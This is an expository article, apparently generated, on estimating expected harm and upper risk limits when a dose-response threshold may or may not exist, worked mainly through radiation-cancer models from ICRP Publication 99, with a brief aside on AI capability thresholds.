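# Expected catastrophic risk when the harm model may have a threshold

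## Harm models, doses and thresholds

A harm model is a rule that gives the expected harm for each level of exposure to something dangerous. Radiation protection uses one to estimate how many extra cancers a dose of radiation will cause. Similar rules link the soot from burning cities to lost harvests, a rise in temperature to the damage it does and, much more loosely, the capability of an AI system to the harm that people could do with it. Some harm models contain a threshold, a level of exposure below which there is no harm. Often nobody knows whether a threshold really exists or where it lies, but governments and companies still have to make decisions about exposures that may fall on either side of it. An estimate of the risk then has to average over the models that might be true, weighting each by its probability.

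Radiation protection has the most developed literature on this problem, partly because scientists can often reconstruct the dose that reached each organ of an exposed person. Land (1981), in *Statistical limitations in relation to sample size*, judged that scientists knew more about dose and response for ionizing radiation than for any other environmental carcinogen. Governments have also needed an answer since the 1950s, when fallout from nuclear tests exposed very large populations to very small doses.

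### Dose, harm and uncertainty

The dose, D, is the amount of the harmful thing. For radiation it is the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (Gy); a milligray (mGy) is a thousandth of a gray. Some sources use the sievert (Sv), which weights the dose by the type of radiation, but for X-rays and gamma rays the two units give the same number. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) gives doses of about 3 mGy to the breast from a screening mammogram and about 25 mGy to the stomach from a CT scan of a child's abdomen. A sudden dose of 5 Gy to the whole body will very probably kill a person who isn't treated promptly.

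*Low-dose Extrapolation of Radiation-Related Cancer Risk* (Land, Jeggo and colleagues, 2004), a draft report for the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), gives a simple example of a harm model. In an imagined population, 10% of people develop cancer over 30 years. A dose of 1 Gy doubles that to 20%, and between zero and 1 Gy the excess risk is proportional to dose. The excess risk from a dose D, in gray, is therefore h(D) = 0.1 × D. Ten milligray adds 0.1 percentage points to each person's risk, or 1,000 cancers in a million people.

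Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. If a chemical leak has a 10% chance of killing 200 people and otherwise kills nobody, the expected harm is 20 deaths, even though 20 deaths is not a possible outcome. The upper limit is the smallest harm that has at least a 95% chance of not being exceeded, which for this leak is 200 deaths. If the chance of the deadly outcome were 4% instead, the expected harm would fall to 8 deaths but the upper limit would fall to zero, because the deaths would lie within the worst 5% of cases, which the limit excludes. People assessing catastrophic risk therefore have reason to look at both numbers.

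Estimates of radiation risk are smoother than that. For American men at low doses, Land and colleagues' mean estimate is that each gray adds about 17% to the usual cancer rate, with a 5% probability that it adds more than 36%. That spread comes partly from statistical uncertainty and partly from expert judgement.

### Four shapes of dose-response

Write *a* for the harm per unit dose and T for the harm threshold, the dose below which there is no harm.

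The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is h(D) = aD, a straight line through the origin. Halving the dose halves the harm, however small the dose already is, so only the total dose across the population matters. With the numbers above, LNT predicts 100 extra cancers whether 10,000 people each receive 100 mGy or a million people each receive 1 mGy. The ICRP introduced LNT in 1959. *The scientific basis for the use of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (Laurier, Billarand and colleagues, 2023) recounts the Commission's reasoning in 1966. Nobody knew whether a threshold existed, so the Commission assumed that even the smallest doses carry a proportionately small risk.

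In the cut-off threshold model, h(D) = 0 for doses up to T and h(D) = aD above it. Doses above T do the same harm as LNT predicts, and at T the harm jumps from zero to aT. Land (2007) notes in *Low-Dose Extrapolation of Radiation-Related Risk* that with a threshold at 2 mGy, a million people who receive 1 mGy each would face no added risk. Land and colleagues use the cut-off version because it keeps the calculations simple. They describe a threshold as the point at which a gradually shrinking risk reaches zero, and do not claim that risk vanishes as abruptly as it does in this model.

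In the shifted threshold model, h(D) = 0 up to T and h(D) = a(D − T) above it, so only the part of the dose beyond the threshold does harm, and harm does not jump at T. The line has the same slope as under LNT but is shifted to the right, so every dose above T does less harm than under LNT by the fixed amount aT. A straight line fitted to cancer data follows this pattern if it meets the vertical axis below zero, although a curve with no threshold can usually produce the same pattern.

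Harm can also rise more steeply at low doses than at high ones, in which case LNT underestimates it. Brenner and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 0.25% of women are extremely prone to breast cancer from radiation. Cancers in this group climb quickly with dose until every member has the disease, after which more radiation adds no cases. If *s* is the group's share of the population and M is the dose at which all its members have the disease, one way to write the result is h(D) = (1 − s)aD + s × min(D/M, 1). The curve is steep up to M and then rises at almost the ordinary slope. Brenner and colleagues knew of no group large and sensitive enough to bend the real curve this much, so the example shows only a possible mechanism.

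The table applies the four models to a million people, with *a* set at 0.1 per gray, T at 10 mGy, the sensitive group at 0.25% and M, chosen arbitrarily, at 100 mGy.

| Extra cancers per million people | 5 mGy | 20 mGy | 100 mGy | 1 Gy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cut-off threshold | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Shifted threshold | 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 99,000 |
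| Steeper at low doses | 624 | 2,495 | 12,475 | 102,250 |

At 1 Gy, the models' highest and lowest cancer estimates differ by about 3%, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish the models by studying people who received that dose. At 5 mGy, the estimates range from no cancers to 624.

Brenner and colleagues also draw a curve that steepens as the dose rises, and one on which a small dose does some good (hormesis). To correct for the steepening curve, assessors divide the risk per unit dose measured at high doses by a dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF) before applying it to low doses. Suppose the true relation is h(D) = aD(1 + bD). The harm per gray is *a* near zero and a(1 + bD) at dose D, so a straight line from the origin to a measurement at D overstates the harm of small doses by a factor of 1 + bD. For leukaemia, the two terms aD and abD² are about equal at 1 Gy, so bD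 is about 1 and the factor is about 2.

In 1991 the ICRP adopted a DDREF of 2 for doses below 0.2 Gy and for larger doses received at less than 0.1 Gy per hour. Land notes that a later American committee preferred 1.5. With a DDREF of 2, a dose of 10 mGy in the example adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's risk instead of 0.1. The line becomes flatter but still passes through the origin, so a DDREF never makes a small dose harmless. No one knows its exact value. The estimate of 0.17 per gray for American men uses a range of possible DDREF values from 0.5 to 5, and a value below 1 would raise the estimate for low doses.

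### Why low doses are hard to observe

Cancer is common without any radiation, and the few cases that a small dose might add disappear in the ordinary variation. The example from Land and colleagues puts numbers on the difficulty. An investigator follows N exposed people for 30 years, divides the number of cancers by N and subtracts the 10% that would have occurred anyway. The answer scatters around the true excess, 0.1 × D, with a standard deviation of √(0.1(1 + D)/N). The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting the excess, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For that the true excess has to be about 2.5 standard deviations, and solving for N gives roughly

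N ≈ 62(1 + D)/D².

When D is well below 1 Gy, the term 1 + D hardly matters, and the required sample size is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the dose. The excess shrinks in proportion to the dose, but the scatter shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of people, so a tenth of the dose takes a hundred times as many people. Land and colleagues give sample sizes of 124 people for 1 Gy, 6,800 for 100 mGy, 624,000 for 10 mGy and 61.9 million for 1 mGy. In the 2007 slides, Land gives 80 for 1 Gy but nearly the same figure as Land and colleagues for 1 mGy. The ICRP's recommended limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, at the low-dose end of that series.

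A smaller study is of little use. Land calculates that a study of 50,000 people exposed to 10 mGy has a 19% chance of a statistically significant result if the excess is real and a 5% chance if it is not. A non-significant result is likely either way, so it supports neither hypothesis. A significant result would be misleading, because the estimated excess has to be above 0.22 percentage points to reach significance, more than twice the true value of 0.1. Someone who collected only the significant findings would badly overestimate the risk.

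The example is optimistic because it assumes that the investigator knows the 10% baseline. Estimating the baseline takes about twice as many people, and nobody can control for every influence that might move a cancer rate from 10% to 10.1%. According to *Importance of engaging in dialogue with the population after a nuclear accident*, which draws on a United Nations report, detecting a 5% relative increase in all cancers takes two perfectly matched groups of 100,000 people. That increase corresponds to a dose of about 100 mSv.

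The long study of the atomic-bomb survivors shows how fragile low-dose estimates are. Analysts can compare exposed survivors with only those people who were within 3 km of the explosions and received almost no radiation, or they can add people who were farther away, a more rural group that may have had different cancer risks to begin with. Land and colleagues report that adding the distant group lowered the estimated slope by 3% when the analysis included higher doses, but substantially when it used only the lowest doses.

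Very large studies can detect harm at lower doses. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (Wojcik and Zölzer, 2024) cites one that followed almost a million children after CT scans and found more blood cancers at 10–15 mGy. The lowest dose at which studies have detected harm depends on how many people they followed, so it does not establish a harm threshold.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

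A harm threshold, if one exists, has a value that doesn't depend on what anyone knows or decides. The radiation dispute is mostly about a universal threshold, a dose that is harmless for every tissue in every person. Land and colleagues observe that if thresholds existed but varied widely between people or organs, radiation protection might become even more complicated than it is under LNT.

A risk threshold is the level of risk that a decision-maker chooses to tolerate. It can produce a dose limit even when the harm model has no harm threshold. Someone who accepts LNT at 0.1 per gray and tolerates an added cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 will allow a dose of 1 mGy. If a million people receive that dose, the model still predicts 100 added cancers. Laurier and colleagues discuss the work of Tubiana and colleagues for the French academies of science and medicine, which proposed "practical thresholds"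 for radiation. These are doses below which the cancer risk, if there is one, is too small to matter clinically. They are risk thresholds expressed in units of dose, and they don't establish whether any dose is harmless.

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer may define it by uplift, the increase in someone's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI system. The developer may set the threshold where it expects serious harm to begin, or lower to leave a margin. The commitment is not evidence that systems below the threshold are harmless. Moving the threshold changes when the safeguards apply but does not change the harm a given system can do.

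## Expected harm when a threshold may or may not exist

A dose of 1 mGy may do the harm that LNT predicts, or it may do none because it lies below a threshold. Land and colleagues show how to allow for both possibilities in a draft that the ICRP published in 2005 as Publication 99. They credit the central formula to *Uncertainty, low-dose extrapolation and the threshold hypothesis*, a 2002 paper by Charles Land, who chaired their task group. The method starts from a no-threshold estimate, including its uncertainty, and then factors in the probability that the dose does no harm.

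### The no-threshold estimate

Land and colleagues measure harm as excess relative risk, the proportion by which radiation raises the usual cancer rate. Their mean estimate for American men, 0.17 per gray, comes from a probability distribution that combines several sources of uncertainty.

Land and colleagues begin with male survivors of the atomic bombs. For men exposed at 40 and observed after 50, the estimated risk has a 90% range of 0.18 to 0.43 per gray from statistical error alone. A correction for errors in the survivors' estimated doses then multiplies the risk by a factor that averages 0.84. The estimate must also be adjusted for the United States, where cancer rates are about 1.3 times as high as in Japan. Radiation might raise an American's risk by the same proportion as a survivor's or by the same absolute amount. There are few data on which is right, so Land and colleagues treat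 every mixture of the two as equally likely. After these adjustments, the mean is 0.25 per gray for a sudden dose of 1 Gy.

For low doses they divide by an uncertain DDREF. They assign a 30% probability to a value of 1.5, 30% to 2, 20% to 1, and 20% to other values between 0.5 and 5. The average of 1/DDREF is about 0.67, which lowers the mean from 0.25 to 0.17. A simulation with 100,000 random draws gives the spread around that mean, including the upper limit of 0.36. The result is close to a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values and no values at or below zero. A lognormal with this mean and upper limit has a median of about 0.146.

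An American man who reaches 40 without cancer has a 45.3% chance of developing it at 50 or later. A relative increase of 17% per gray would add 7.7 percentage points per gray to that chance. If a million such men each received 1 mGy, the no-threshold estimate would be 77 extra cancers, with an upper limit of 163.

### A factor of zero or one

To bring in the threshold, Land and colleagues multiply the uncertain risk per gray, R, by a factor B:

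B = 0 with probability p, and B = 1 with probability 1 − p.

The factor multiplying the no-threshold risk is zero if the dose lies below a harm threshold, and one if there is no threshold or the dose is above it. The threshold probability p is the probability that a particular dose lies below a threshold, so it stays the same or falls as the dose rises.

In the simplest case, the threshold is known with certainty to be 10 mGy. Then p is 1 for doses up to 10 mGy and 0 for higher doses. The mean and the upper limit are zero up to the threshold, and above it they are the same as they would be without one. Land and colleagues say that people who believe in a threshold usually imagine this case, though perhaps with a different dose.

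Now suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability that there is a threshold at 10 mGy and a 50% probability that there is no threshold. For doses below 10 mGy, p is now 0.5. Half of the probability distribution for the risk is at zero, and the other half has the shape of the original lognormal. Above 10 mGy nothing changes, because a dose there does its full harm whether or not the threshold exists.

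That last result depends on the cut-off model. Under the shifted threshold model, a threshold at T also reduces the harm of doses above it, by aT. If the threshold exists with probability p, the expected harm of a dose D above T is

(1 − p) × aD + p × a(D − T) = aD − paT.

With a risk of 0.1 per gray, a possible threshold at 10 mGy and p = 0.5, a dose of 20 mGy to each of a million people would cause an expected 1,500 cancers. The cut-off model gives 2,000. The two models agree below 10 mGy, because the dose is harmless in both if the threshold exists. The rest of the calculation concerns doses in that range.

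### Why the mean falls in a straight line

The expected risk per gray is the average over the two possibilities:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.17 = (1 − p) × 0.17.

Each percentage point of probability that moves from "no threshold" to "threshold" lowers the mean by 0.0017 per gray, so the mean falls linearly with p and reaches zero only at p = 1. At p = 0.5 the mean is 0.085 per gray, or about 39 extra cancers among the million men who each receive 1 mGy. Nobody should expect to see 39, even with perfect data, because it is the average of zero, the number if the threshold exists, and 77, the best estimate if it doesn't.

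The 0.17 in this formula has to be the average risk given that the dose is not below a threshold. Land and colleagues use the same distribution whatever the value of p, which assumes that the reasons for expecting a threshold are unrelated to the size of the risk if there isn't one. This is convenient but not obviously right. Someone who thinks a threshold is likely because cells repair small amounts of damage very well would probably also expect a low risk per gray if that repair were slightly imperfect. For that person, 0.17 is too high a starting point, and the assessor should choose the distribution and p together.

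### Why the upper limit stays high and then collapses

To find the upper limit, write F(x) for the probability that the no-threshold risk is at most x. With a possible threshold, the risk is at most x if the threshold exists or if it doesn't and the no-threshold risk is at most x. The probability of that is p + (1 − p)F(x). Setting it equal to 0.95 and solving for x gives the formula that Land and colleagues take from the 2002 paper:

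upper limit = F⁻¹((0.95 − p)/(1 − p)) for p below 0.95, and zero for p of 0.95 or more.

F⁻¹ converts a probability into a risk. At p = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, so the upper limit is the 90th percentile of the no-threshold distribution, about 0.30 per gray.

Among a thousand equally likely cases, the upper limit is the value that only the 50 worst exceed. At p = 0, all thousand risks are positive, and those 50 are the top 5%. At p = 0.5, 500 of the risks are zero, so the 50 worst are the top 10% of the other 500. In general, the limit is the value that a share 0.05/(1 − p) of the no-threshold distribution exceeds.

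| Threshold probability p | Mean risk per gray | Share of no-threshold distribution above the limit | Upper limit per gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 5% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.136 | 6.25% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.0085 | 100% | 0 |

The values come from the lognormal fit. They agree with a table in Land's 2007 slides for threshold probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

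Raising p from 0 to 0.5 halves the mean but lowers the upper limit by less than a fifth, because the limit moves only from the top 5% of the no-threshold distribution to the top 10%. This share, 0.05/(1 − p), grows slowly at first and then very fast. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.95, it rises from half of the distribution to all of it, and the limit drops from the median to zero. Land and colleagues place the start of the sharp fall in the limit at a threshold probability of 80–90% and conclude that an appreciable risk at low doses remains possible unless there is agreement that a threshold is very likely.

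At p = 0.95 the mean, 0.0085, is above the upper limit because, as with the chemical leak, the mean includes an unlikely harm that the limit leaves out. The limit falls to zero at p = 0.95 because it is a 95% limit. A 99% limit would start at about 0.52 per gray, would still be about 0.23 at p = 0.95 and would reach zero only at p = 0.99. The choice of limit matters in practice, since an American compensation scheme for nuclear workers, which Land describes in the slides, judges claims by the 99th percentile of the probability that radiation caused the cancer.

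The lower limit behaves in the opposite way. Without a threshold, there is a 5% chance that the risk is below about 0.06 per gray. With a possible threshold, the corresponding limit is F⁻¹((0.05 − p)/(1 − p)), which is zero once p reaches 0.05. So even if the probability of a threshold is only just above 5%, we can't be 95% confident that the dose does any harm.

People in a dispute over radiation tend to look at different numbers. According to Land and colleagues, someone averse to risk may ask how high the risk could reasonably be, while someone who mainly wants to avoid the cost of reducing exposure may demand proof that it is high enough to worry about. Suppose both accept a 20% probability that a threshold exists. The upper limit falls only from 0.36 to 0.34, so the person worried about cancer has little reason to relax. The lower limit falls from 0.06 to zero, so the person worried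 about cost can correctly say that nobody has proved any harm. Both have read the same distribution correctly, and an assessor who reported only the mean would conceal why they disagree.

### A threshold probability as a larger DDREF

Dividing the risk by a DDREF of k multiplies its mean by 1/k. A threshold probability multiplies the mean by 1 − p. The two have the same effect when

k = 1/(1 − p).

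A threshold probability of 0.5 therefore reduces the mean as much as a DDREF of 2, and a probability of 0.8 reduces it as much as a DDREF of 5. If the assessor has already applied a DDREF, the two factors multiply. The uncertain DDREF in the example reduces the mean by a factor of about 1.5, and a threshold probability of 0.5 reduces it by a further factor of 2, for a combined factor of about 3.

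Land and colleagues mistakenly give the equivalent DDREF as 1/p, or as 1/E(p) when p is uncertain and E(p) is its average. The mean is proportional to 1 − p, as they had just stated, so the DDREF should be 1/(1 − p), with E(p) replacing p when p is uncertain. The two expressions agree only at p = 0.5. With 1/p, a threshold probability of 0.2 would divide the risk by 5 instead of 1.25, and a probability close to zero would divide it by an enormous number, so ruling out a threshold would make the radiation harmless. The error seems to have remained in the final report, because the 2011 Japanese translation of ICRP Publication 99 also has 1/p and 1/E(p). The translators noticed a different error in the same chapter, where the product of 0.066 and 45.3% appears as 1.1% instead of 3.0%. Neither error affects the means and upper limits in the threshold examples.

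In the summary of the published report, Land and colleagues conclude more generally that, unless a threshold is virtually certain, allowing for one has the same effect as an uncertain increase in the DDREF and is "merely a variation on the result obtained by ignoring the possibility of a threshold". A later ICRP consultation draft says this holds unless the threshold is both virtually certain and restricted to a much narrower range of values than current knowledge allows.

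The factor B has exactly the same effect as a DDREF that equals 1 with probability 1 − p and is infinite with probability p. But assessors don't normally consider infinite values, and an ordinary DDREF affects the upper limit quite differently. Land and colleagues calculate the risk with a DDREF distribution from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which gives a mean of 0.12 per gray and an upper limit of 0.20. Keeping the original DDREF distribution and adding a threshold probability of 0.3 gives the same mean but an upper limit of 0.33. The upper limits differ because the agency's DDREF makes every possible risk smaller, whereas the possible threshold leaves the high risks as large as before and makes them somewhat less probable. Lowering the upper limit to 0.20 with a threshold alone would require a p of about 0.82.

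"Merely a variation" is a fair description for moderate values of p. For women, the no-threshold mean is 0.355 per gray, and a threshold probability of 0.5 reduces it to about 0.18, still slightly above the no-threshold mean for men. For high values of p, the phrase understates the effect. A threshold probability of 0.9 is some way short of virtual certainty, yet it divides the mean by 10, twice the largest DDREF that Land and colleagues' distribution allows. Anyone who held that view would expect far fewer cancers, even though the upper limit would still be 0.15 per gray.

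### When the threshold probability is itself uncertain

An assessor may be unwilling to name a single value of p. Two experts might disagree, one giving a threshold at 10 mGy a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, and the assessor might have no reason to trust either more than the other. The probability that the threshold exists is then

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5.

Once the assessor has weighted the experts, their disagreement makes no further difference to the estimate. The mean is 0.085 and the upper limit 0.30, as if both had said 0.5. The same holds for any probability distribution over p, wide or narrow. The threshold exists with probability E(p), so the mean is (1 − E(p)) × 0.17, and E(p) also replaces p in the formula for the upper limit.

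The probability p has to be averaged across the experts before the upper limit or the equivalent DDREF is calculated. The two experts' own upper limits are 0.35 and 0.15, and their average, 0.25, is too low. Their equivalent DDREFs are 1.1 and 10, which average about 5.6, but the correct equivalent is 2. If every value of p from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the average of 1/(1 − p) would be infinite, while the correct equivalent would still be 2.

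Land and colleagues calculate results for six distributions for p, again with a possible threshold at 10 mGy. In one, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The others are triangular, with a single most likely value and probabilities that fall in a straight line towards 0 and 1. The table compares these results with the upper limits from drawing a factor of zero or one.

| Distribution of p | Average p | Mean per gray (Land and colleagues) | Upper limit (Land and colleagues) | Upper limit with a zero-or-one factor |
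|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Triangular, most likely value 0 | 0.33 | 0.115 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Triangular, most likely value 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.104 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Triangular, most likely value 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Triangular, most likely value 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.072 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Triangular, most likely value 1 | 0.67 | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

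The means match the formula, apart from small differences due to rounding and simulation. The largest difference is in the third row, where the formula gives about 0.10 and Land and colleagues report 0.104. Even when the most likely value of p is 1, the expected risk is a third of the no-threshold figure, because p averages only two-thirds.

Land and colleagues' upper limits are too low in every row. Two of their distributions for p, the probability that a threshold exists, have a mean of 0.5 and so should share an upper limit, but the reported limits are 0.23 and 0.21. According to the labels on their simulation output, the program drew a risk from the no-threshold distribution in each trial, drew a value of p, and multiplied the risk by 1 − p. It never drew the zero or one that would decide whether the threshold existed. Repeating the multiplication with the lognormal fit reproduces all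 six of their upper limits to within about a percentage point. The Japanese translation has the same six pairs of means and limits, so the published report evidently kept them.

Multiplying by 1 − p gives the correct mean, since the average of B is 1 − p. But it makes the upper limit too low, because it averages the two possibilities before the limit is calculated. If p is exactly 0.5, multiplying halves every possible risk and gives a 95% upper limit of 0.18 per gray. But there is a 50% chance that there is no threshold, and in that case the risk has about a 35% chance of being above 0.18. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is therefore about 18%, not 5%. For the last row of the table, the chance of exceeding the reported limit of 0.17 is about 13%.

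Correcting the limits strengthens Land and colleagues' argument that a possible threshold leaves the upper limit fairly high unless the threshold is very likely. With a zero-or-one factor, the limit in the last row rises from 0.17 to 0.26, which is over 70% of its no-threshold value.

Multiplication would be right if each person had their own threshold and p were the share of the population whose threshold lay above the dose. A million men who each received 1 mGy would then suffer 1 − p times the no-threshold number of cancers, because the radiation could harm only those whose threshold was below 1 mGy. Uncertainty about p would be uncertainty about how many men were unharmed, and the reported limits would be correct for the population as a whole. For one man chosen at random, the dose would still be either above or below his threshold, so his no-threshold risk would again have to be multiplied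 by one or zero.

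## Expected harm when the position of the threshold is unknown

An assessor can be certain that a threshold exists without knowing whether a particular dose lies above it. Land and colleagues consider a threshold that certainly exists and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 25 mGy. Doses up to 5 mGy are then certainly harmless. Between 5 and 25 mGy, the expected harm rises gradually, even if the true harm begins with a jump. How fast it rises depends on the chance that the threshold lies below the dose and on whether the threshold reduces the harm of doses above it.

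### Averaging over the possible thresholds

The threshold probability now changes with the dose, so write it as p(D). In this example,

p(D) = (25 − D)/20 for doses between 5 and 25 mGy,

which falls from 1 at the bottom of the range to 0 at the top. In the cut-off model, the expected harm is again the no-threshold harm, aD, times the probability that the dose is above the threshold:

expected harm = aD × (1 − p(D)).

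A dose of 15 mGy has an even chance of exceeding the threshold, so its expected harm is half what it would be with no threshold. At the illustrative risk of 0.1 per gray, if a million people each receive 15 mGy, the expected number of extra cancers is 750, compared with 1,500 under LNT.

In the shifted model, only the excess over the threshold does harm:

expected harm = a × the average of (D − T), counting it as zero whenever T is above D.

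At 15 mGy there is again a 50% chance that T lies below the dose. If it does, it lies between 5 and 15 mGy and averages 10 mGy, so the dose exceeds it by 5 mGy on average. In the other half of cases the excess is zero, which makes the expected excess 2.5 mGy. This is a sixth of the dose, so the expected number of cancers is 250. The shape of the harm model matters as much here as the probability, because 15 mGy has the same 50% chance of being harmless in both models, but the expected harm is about 17% of the no-threshold figure in this model and 50% in the other.

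The factor of three comes from how the two models treat the part of the dose below the threshold. The dose can be divided into 15 slices of 1 mGy, stacked from zero upwards. In the shifted model, only slices above the threshold do harm, so the five lowest never do. In the cut-off model, once the whole dose exceeds the threshold, every slice does harm, including those below it. Adding up the slices gives a general formula for expected harm in the shifted model, a × ∫₀ᴰ (1 − p(t)) dt, where 1 − p(t) is the chance that the slice at level t lies above the threshold.

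| Dose to each of a million people | Linear no-threshold | Cut-off, T between 5 and 25 mGy | Shifted, T between 5 and 25 mGy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mGy | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 mGy | 1,000 | 250 | 63 |
| 15 mGy | 1,500 | 750 | 250 |
| 20 mGy | 2,000 | 1,500 | 563 |
| 25 mGy | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 50 mGy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |

Treating the unknown threshold as if it were certain to equal its average, 15 mGy, would be a mistake. Both models would then predict no cancers from a dose of 15 mGy, even though the threshold may be lower. The substitution works only at doses where the uncertainty doesn't affect the expected number of cancers, such as those above 25 mGy. At those doses, the cut-off model gives the same answer as LNT, and the shifted model gives 1,500 fewer cancers than LNT, as it would if the threshold were known to be 15 mGy.

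The cut-off column also rises more steeply than LNT in the uncertain range. Going from 15 to 16 mGy adds 100 expected cancers under LNT, about 53 in the shifted model and 130 in the cut-off model. The cut-off increase is largest because the extra milligray raises both the dose and the probability that the whole dose is harmful. Compared with someone who believes in LNT, someone who believes in a cut-off threshold should therefore expect less total harm from 16 mGy but more benefit from reducing the dose slightly.

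The upper limit follows from p(D) as before. In the cut-off model, the limit at 15 mGy is about 0.30 per gray for American men, since p is 0.5. The limit is zero for doses up to 6 mGy, where p is at least 0.95, although there is a small chance that the threshold is between 5 and 6 mGy. Land and colleagues conclude that even if a threshold certainly exists, there is still some probability of an appreciable risk at low doses.

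### Threshold probabilities that rise as the dose falls

Few people are certain that a threshold exists. Land and colleagues thought their last example probably came closest to the state of knowledge in 2004, because it leaves open both whether there is a threshold and where it would be. But they added that the evidence tended to favour a model without one. In this example, they give each dose one of the triangular distributions for p, with an average threshold probability of a third at 10 mGy, a half at 1 mGy and two-thirds at 0.1 mGy.

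| Dose | Average threshold probability | Mean excess relative risk per gray | Expected cancers per million American men | Same, without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mGy | 0.33 | 11.5% | 520 | 770 |
| 1 mGy | 0.50 | 8.6% | 39 | 77 |
| 0.1 mGy | 0.67 | 5.7% | 2.6 | 7.7 |

Without a threshold, the mean would be 17% per gray at every dose, so cutting the dose by a factor of 100 would also cut the cancers by a factor of 100. Here it cuts them by a factor of about 200, which is a modest departure from proportionality for someone who thinks 0.1 mGy is twice as likely to be harmless as harmful. The corresponding upper limits, with a zero-or-one factor, are about 32%, 30% and 26% per gray.

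The three averages also imply a rough distribution for the threshold. It has a one-in-three chance of being above 10 mGy, a one-in-six chance of being between 1 and 10 mGy, and a one-in-six chance of being between 0.1 and 1 mGy. The remaining third covers thresholds below 0.1 mGy and the possibility that there is none. With this distribution, the choice between the cut-off and shifted models matters much less. At 10 mGy, the expected harm is 67% of the no-threshold harm under the cut-off model and between 48% and 65% under the shifted model, depending on where the threshold lies within each band. If the threshold is below 10 mGy, it is probably far below, so subtracting it from the dose removes little. The choice of model matters most when the likely thresholds are not far below the dose, as in the 5–25 mGy example.

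Unlike under LNT, the total dose does not determine the expected harm. Giving a million people 1 mGy each involves the same total dose as giving 10,000 people 100 mGy each, but in this example the expected harm from the smaller doses is only half of what it would be with no threshold. For the larger doses, it is at least two-thirds under the cut-off model, since p cannot be higher at 100 mGy than at 10 mGy.

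At the lowest doses, the expected harm depends heavily on whether the assessor allows for the possibility that there is no threshold. If the probability of no threshold is q, then p(D) cannot exceed 1 − q, and the mean risk per gray cannot fall below q times its no-threshold value. If q is above zero, the expected harm near zero dose is a straight line through the origin with a gentler slope than LNT. If q is zero, the risk per gray shrinks towards zero as the dose does. For example, if a cut-off threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25 mGy, the expected harm in that range is proportional to the square of the dose, so halving the dose reduces the expected harm to a quarter.

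### One shared threshold or many individual ones

The range from 5 to 25 mGy could reflect uncertainty about a single threshold or real differences between people's thresholds. Land and colleagues consider a variant of their example in which everyone has a threshold but its level varies across the population. They call this mathematically "essentially the same" as the single unknown threshold. The risk to a person chosen at random and the expected number of cancers in a population are the same in both cases, but the possible totals are very different.

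Suppose the cut-off model applies to the million people who each receive 15 mGy, with a risk of exactly 0.1 per gray. If they all share one threshold, there is a 50% chance that nobody is harmed and a 50% chance of about 1,500 cancers. If each person has their own threshold, about half a million people are above theirs, each with a 0.15% chance of cancer. The total will be close to 750, with a standard deviation of only 27. The 95% upper limits are about 1,550 for the shared threshold and 795 for individual ones. A larger population makes individual differences average out more completely, but does not reduce the uncertainty about a shared threshold. Physical catastrophes can have a single threshold for everyone, which also makes the harm all or nothing.

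Thresholds may well vary between people as well as being unknown. Suppose that the typical threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 20 mGy, and that people's own thresholds are spread evenly within 5 mGy of it. If the typical threshold is 10 mGy, everyone's threshold is below 15 mGy and the dose causes about 1,500 cancers. If it is 20 mGy, the dose causes none. If every value between 10 and 20 mGy is equally likely, then every total between zero and 1,500 is also equally likely, apart from a little random scatter, and the expected number is still 750.

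*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) makes the distinction between individual and population dose-responses one of its four basic principles. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier proposal from a 2007 workshop that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Johns Hopkins University organised for 17 experts. The aim was to state how high the risk could be for a person at a given percentile of sensitivity, and with what confidence. An assessor might say that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 for someone more sensitive than 99% of the population, with 95% confidence. Giving both percentages lets a reader distinguish variation between people (the 99%) from uncertainty about the risk (the 95%).

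Whether everyone has the same threshold also affects what a study can establish. If they do, convincing evidence of harm at 15 mGy shows that the shared threshold is below 15 mGy. If thresholds vary, the same evidence shows only that some people's thresholds are below 15 mGy, and that dose may be safe for the rest.

### The people with the lowest thresholds

For many poisons, assessors use a simpler model than the one for radiation. Hattis (1999) explains that many toxic effects occur when a chemical puts more stress on the body's self-regulating processes than they can absorb. Each person therefore has a threshold and shows the effect only if the dose exceeds it. Chance plays no further part, so the share of people affected is the share whose thresholds lie below the dose.

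Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, give a common version of this model, in which the logarithms of people's thresholds follow a bell curve:

share affected = Φ((log D − μ)/σ).

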